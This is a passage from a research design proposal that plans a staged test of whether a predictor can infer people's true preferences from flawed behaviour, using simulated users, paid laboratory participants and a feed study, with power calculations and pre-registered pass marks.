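The main score is the average of two accuracies, one on reversed pairs and one on ordinary pairs. A perfect predictor of behaviour would get 0% of reversed pairs and 100% of ordinary ones, for a score of 50%. A predictor that assumed everyone does the opposite of what they want would also score 50%. Noisy users still go for the better object more often, so they have few reversed pairs and plain accuracy is enough for them.

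### Comparison arms

The team should run the following alternatives on the same test questions.

| Comparison arm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Pure behaviour predictor | Measuring how well predicted actions can stand in for utility |
| Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes Boltzmann rationality | Checking whether labelled users help more than a standard assumption |
| Population baseline | Measuring how much shared taste explains |
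| The same predictor, given another user's record | Checking whether the user's own record helped |
| The same predictor, with shuffled labels | Finding leaks in the code |
| The true utility | Checking the scoring, since it should get 100% |

The pure behaviour predictor learns from the same records to predict which object a user will end up with, and the team treats that object as the preferred one. The test needs this arm because a model can predict behaviour well and still estimate utility very badly, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

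For the shuffled arm, the team randomly reassigns the utilities among users before any other processing, in both the training and test data. The records then contain no information about any user's taste, so the predictor should do no better than the population baseline. If it does better, the code is leaking the answers into the inputs. A similar check would have exposed the stray brackets in LoRe's data, because the brackets would have moved with the shuffled choices.

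The true utility is an unrealistic ceiling, since a predictor can't learn everything about a user from 20 flawed games. The team can get a more realistic ceiling by training the same network on users of the held-out kind. If the best baseline scores 60% and this network scores 84%, a predictor that scores 72% without training on that kind of user has closed half of the gap between them.

### How many simulated users

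The team could start with 80, 320 and 1,280 training users of each kind, matching the numbers of tasks in Schwarzer and colleagues' robot experiments. It could label each user with the utilities of all 48 known objects. If the score is still rising clearly at 1,280, the team should try 5,120, about as many as in the gridworld comparison with Shah and colleagues' method, because it can conclude little from a failure while adding users still raises the score.

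A thousand test users of each kind and five training runs from different random starts would be enough to make chance differences small. The test needs little computing power. Schwarzer and colleagues' robot experiments, which were much more demanding than a gridworld, needed at most 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, and each training run finished within a day.

### Stage two: people with assigned payoffs

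A researcher can decide what a token is worth to a participant by promising to buy it. The economist Vernon Smith set out this method, called induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). It assumes that people choosing freely between two otherwise identical options will take the one that pays more. A participant may not care about plastic tokens, but if the researcher pays 50p for a red one and 10p for a blue one, the participant has a reason to prefer red.

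*Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) describes several ways researchers can lose control of these values. Participants may find the task tiring, so Smith paid traders in his market experiments an extra 5 cents per trade. They may care about what others earn, which researchers can usually prevent by keeping payoffs private. They may also enjoy the game itself, which does no harm if they enjoy it more when they earn more. Because researchers can't observe how much effort a choice takes, Smith concluded that they know only its gross value to the participant, not its net value.

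Reddy and colleagues show how people behave when an observer knows their goal. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. Each had 9 to 18 practice games, then five attempts at each of nine landing sites. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 6.4 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but only 1.9 to the statement that they landed between the flags. Their play made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this to build an assistant that inferred where players were trying to go, and with its help players landed successfully much more often.

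Reddy and colleagues told participants what their goals were and don't mention paying them for successful landings. Smith thought that experiments with make-believe profits could be useful, but that their results were more likely to depend on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task. Stage two should therefore pay participants for how well they do.

Participants can play the same gridworld as the simulated users. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a precedent for this: *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Lunar Lander both for simulated pilots and for people, who can see the flags at the landing site. Nobody could memorise 64 prices, so the payoff should be a rule, such as 10p for any object, 20p more if it is red and nothing if it is large. The rule also sets the value of objects that never appear in the participant's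 games. Each person should play in four ways:

- normally
- with two seconds for each move
- with scrambled buttons
- by pointing at an object for a moment, without being able to collect it

When participants point at objects, the computer can collect the object that pays the most some of the time. This gives participants a reason to point clearly without the payment revealing what they pointed at.

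Each of the 48 participants plays 40 games, with four ways of playing, two payoff rules for each way and five games per rule. Several rules per person are important because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, if someone pursues only one goal, an observer can explain everything they do by supposing that they think every action leads to it. People improve with practice, so participants should have practice games first and then play in the four ways in a random order.

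The team fine-tunes the stage-one predictor on 36 participants playing in three of the four ways, then tests it on the other 12 playing in the fourth. It rotates the groups until everyone has been tested in every way. If accuracy is around 70%, with ten test pairs for each payoff rule and a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same person, the test can detect a difference of about 4.6 percentage points from a fixed benchmark. Paying participants an average of £12 each would cost less than £600.

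Five more games in which every object pays the same would show whether participants prefer some objects for reasons other than money. If someone nearly always takes red objects in these games, the payoffs don't fully control what they value. The objects in each test pair should also differ by at least 10p, so that small preferences rarely outweigh the money. Even then, the payoffs establish only the order of the utilities, since someone may not value 50p exactly five times as much as 10p.

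A failure in stage two could have several causes. Smith (2002) notes in *Method in Experiment* that every experiment tests a theory together with other assumptions, such as that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions clear. The team can check these two assumptions by giving participants a short quiz on the rules and doubling the payoffs for a random half of them. If the predictor does much better with the higher payoffs, the original ones were probably too low.

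### Stage three: people's own preferences

The last stage needs outcomes that people can try within a few weeks, and that they sometimes choose and later regret. Short articles and videos are suitable. The team recruits 100 people and proceeds as follows:

1. For a week, participants browse a feed for 15 minutes a day. The software records what they open, skip and finish, and this becomes their behaviour record.
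2. They then choose between the items in 40 new pairs, seeing only titles and short summaries. Ten of the pairs appear twice, in opposite orders.
3. Over the next two weeks, they read or watch both items in every pair, whichever they chose. At three minutes each, 80 items take four hours, or about 17 minutes a day.
4. Two weeks later, they see each pair again with a reminder of what the items contained, and say which they would rather have spent their time on. They have as long as they like, and ten pairs again appear twice.

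The pairs should come from a pool of about 200, so that around 20 people judge each one. A pilot can remove pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, since these reveal little about individuals. The predictor receives only the behaviour record and must predict both the first choice and the later judgement. The comparison arms are the same as before, except that no true utility is available.

### What the later judgement can certify

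The later judgement can reveal that a person chose an item because of a misleading title or a passing impulse. If someone opens every celebrity story but says, after reading one and a science article, that they would rather have spent the time on the science article, that is evidence that their clicks overstate how much they value gossip. A predictor that can foresee that judgement from the behaviour record is doing more than predicting clicks.

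However, many apparent changes of mind will be noise. Suppose each answer matches the person's preference at the time with probability 0.9. Two answers would then differ 18% of the time even if nobody changed their mind. If the first choice and the later judgement differ on 25% of pairs, people's preferences have really changed on only about 11%:

0.18 + 0.64 × 0.11 ≈ 0.25

About 36% of the apparent changes would be real. On the pairs where the answers differ, a predictor that perfectly represented people's considered preferences would therefore get only about 68% of the later answers right, and one that represented only their original preferences would get about 32%. We need the repeated pairs to estimate these figures, because without the figures a score of 68% could look mediocre.

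Even a stable judgement isn't the same as utility. Answering a question is itself behaviour, as Christiano's argument about the smoker implies, so trusting the answer over the clicks is another normative assumption. People may say they preferred the science article because that sounds better, defend whatever they chose first, or forget how much they enjoyed something. The items might also have changed people's tastes, so that their earlier and later judgements differ without either being simply mistaken.

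The team can reduce some of these problems by keeping the answers private and not reminding participants what they chose. It can also give the answers consequences by using some of the later judgements to select a feed that participants have to use for a week. Finally, it can ask a random half of participants after two days instead of two weeks. If the two groups' judgements differ greatly, there may be no single considered judgement to predict.

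This method can't compare outcomes that people can't try briefly, such as two careers, which nobody can sample in three minutes each. The judgement also reflects only the facts and experiences that the study provided. A correct prediction would therefore show only what a person endorses about some articles after reading them, not what they would value after learning everything relevant.

### How many people

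With N people and m test pairs each, the standard error of a predictor's accuracy p is approximately

√(p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (N × m))

Here ρ measures how much more alike one person's results are than those of different people. Suppose 100 people (N) give 40 answers each (m), the accuracy (p) is 65%, and ρ is 0.05. Then 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 2.95, so the 4,000 answers contain about as much information as 4,000 / 2.95 ≈ 1,356 independent ones, and the standard error of the accuracy is 1.3 percentage points. An accuracy of 65% is realistic, since Eldagla and colleagues got between 64% and 67% on real preferences.

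With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.6 points. This applies to a comparison with a fixed benchmark, such as an accuracy of 65% that the team specified beforehand. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give 2.1 points, which is too low. The error can be much larger on other tests, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independent answers on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

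Recruiting more people helps more than asking each person more questions. Using 80 pairs per person lowers the detectable difference from 3.6 points to 3.3, while using 200 people lowers it to 2.6. Sharing pairs between people adds some uncertainty. If results for the same pair also had a correlation of 0.05 across the 20 people who judged it, the standard error would rise from 1.3 points to 1.5.

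Stage three mainly tests whether a person's own record predicts better than somebody else's, so it compares two predictors instead of comparing one with a benchmark. If the two were tested on separate sets of equally difficult questions and their errors were unrelated, the detectable difference would be 5.1 points. A paired comparison gives both predictors the same questions and subtracts their scores on each one. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share D of the questions, D replaces p(1 − p) in the formula.

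| Share of pairs on which the predictors disagree | Standard error of the difference | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 45.5% (unrelated errors) | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |
| 23% | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 5% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. If the same is true here, the predictors would disagree on about 23% of pairs, and the detectable difference would again be 3.6 points. A personal predictor that makes only small adjustments to a population baseline would disagree with it less often, which would make the test more sensitive. But if the two disagree on only 5% of pairs, the personal predictor can be at most 5 points better.

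The table assumes that ρ is still 0.05 for the differences. It could be higher, because personal data might help a few people a lot and others not at all. If ρ were 0.15 and the predictors disagreed on 10% of pairs, the detectable difference would be 3.7 points instead of 2.4. A pilot with 20 people would give a rough estimate of D but a poor one of ρ, so the team should plan for a higher ρ than the pilot suggests.

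If the predictor is a language model, the randomness of its answers adds noise, which the team can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Pass marks

The team should publish its pass marks before collecting data, or it will be tempted to choose whichever measure looks best. The following pass marks would be reasonable.

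| Stage | Pass | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| One | The predictor closes at least half of the gap between the best baseline and the network trained on the held-out kind, for at least six of the eight kinds, including tempted and mirrored users | It closes less than a quarter of the gap for most kinds, and adding training users doesn't help |
| Two | With new people playing in a new way, it beats every baseline by at least 5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero | The 95% interval for its advantage over some baseline is entirely below 5 points |
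| Three | On later judgements, it beats the population baseline and the other-user control by at least 4 points, and the 95% intervals exclude zero | The 95% interval for one of these advantages is entirely below 4 points |

Any result in between is inconclusive, and the team would need more data. With a standard error of 1.3 points, a predictor with no real advantage over a given baseline would have about an 87% chance of failing clearly in stage three. A predictor with a true advantage of 4 points would reach the 4-point mark half of the time, and one with a true advantage of about 5.1 points would reach it 80% of the time. A team that cares about smaller gains should lower the mark and recruit more people.

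The team should also check that the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method that compared two samples from the same model, which should not differ, and included cases with a known effect. The team could similarly compare two copies of the predictor trained from different random starts. It could also add artificial tastes of several strengths to the stage-three data to find the weakest taste the test can detect.

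### Results that look like success

Several encouraging results would not support the claim.

| Result | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The predictor gets nearly all of the users' moves right | A model can predict moves well with almost useless rewards |
| It beats a pretrained reward model but not the other-user control | It may have learned only what most people like |
| Its average over all eight kinds of user is high | Good results on noisy users can hide failures on tempted ones |
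| It gets most reversed pairs right but most ordinary pairs wrong | It may assume that everybody acts against their own interests |
| It does just as well using only the five objects that users kept or threw away | It has learned nothing from the flawed behaviour |
| It does well on first choices but not on later judgements | It may be predicting impulses |
| One of the eight kinds shows a significant advantage | With eight independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm |

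The last problem has a standard solution, the Holm procedure. It compares the smallest of the eight p-values with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies this correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. The library can also calculate how many questions are needed and allow for repeated answers from the same source.

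### What a pass would license

Passing stage one would show that a network given other users' true utilities can learn to separate utility from several kinds of error, and can apply this to an error it hasn't seen. That would justify spending money on stage two. It would not be evidence about people, since the team wrote both the errors and the utilities.

Passing stage two would show that the predictor can work out what people are trying to do despite their mistakes. This could justify trials of assistants for tasks with clear goals, such as helping someone steer a robot arm with awkward controls. It would not show that the predictor can recognise a craving or a mistaken belief about what would make someone happy, because the payoffs make clear what the participant should want. Smith thought that laboratory results should carry over to other settings with similar conditions, but that only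 further tests could establish whether they do.

A pass in stage three would justify using the predictor to recommend articles and videos like those tested to people like the participants, as long as they can easily reject the recommendations. It would not justify letting a system search millions of options for the highest predicted utility, because the test covered only 200 pairs and a search would favour the options whose utility the predictor overestimates most. Before allowing a wider search, the team would have to use the predictor to select from progressively larger sets and ask people to judge the selections.
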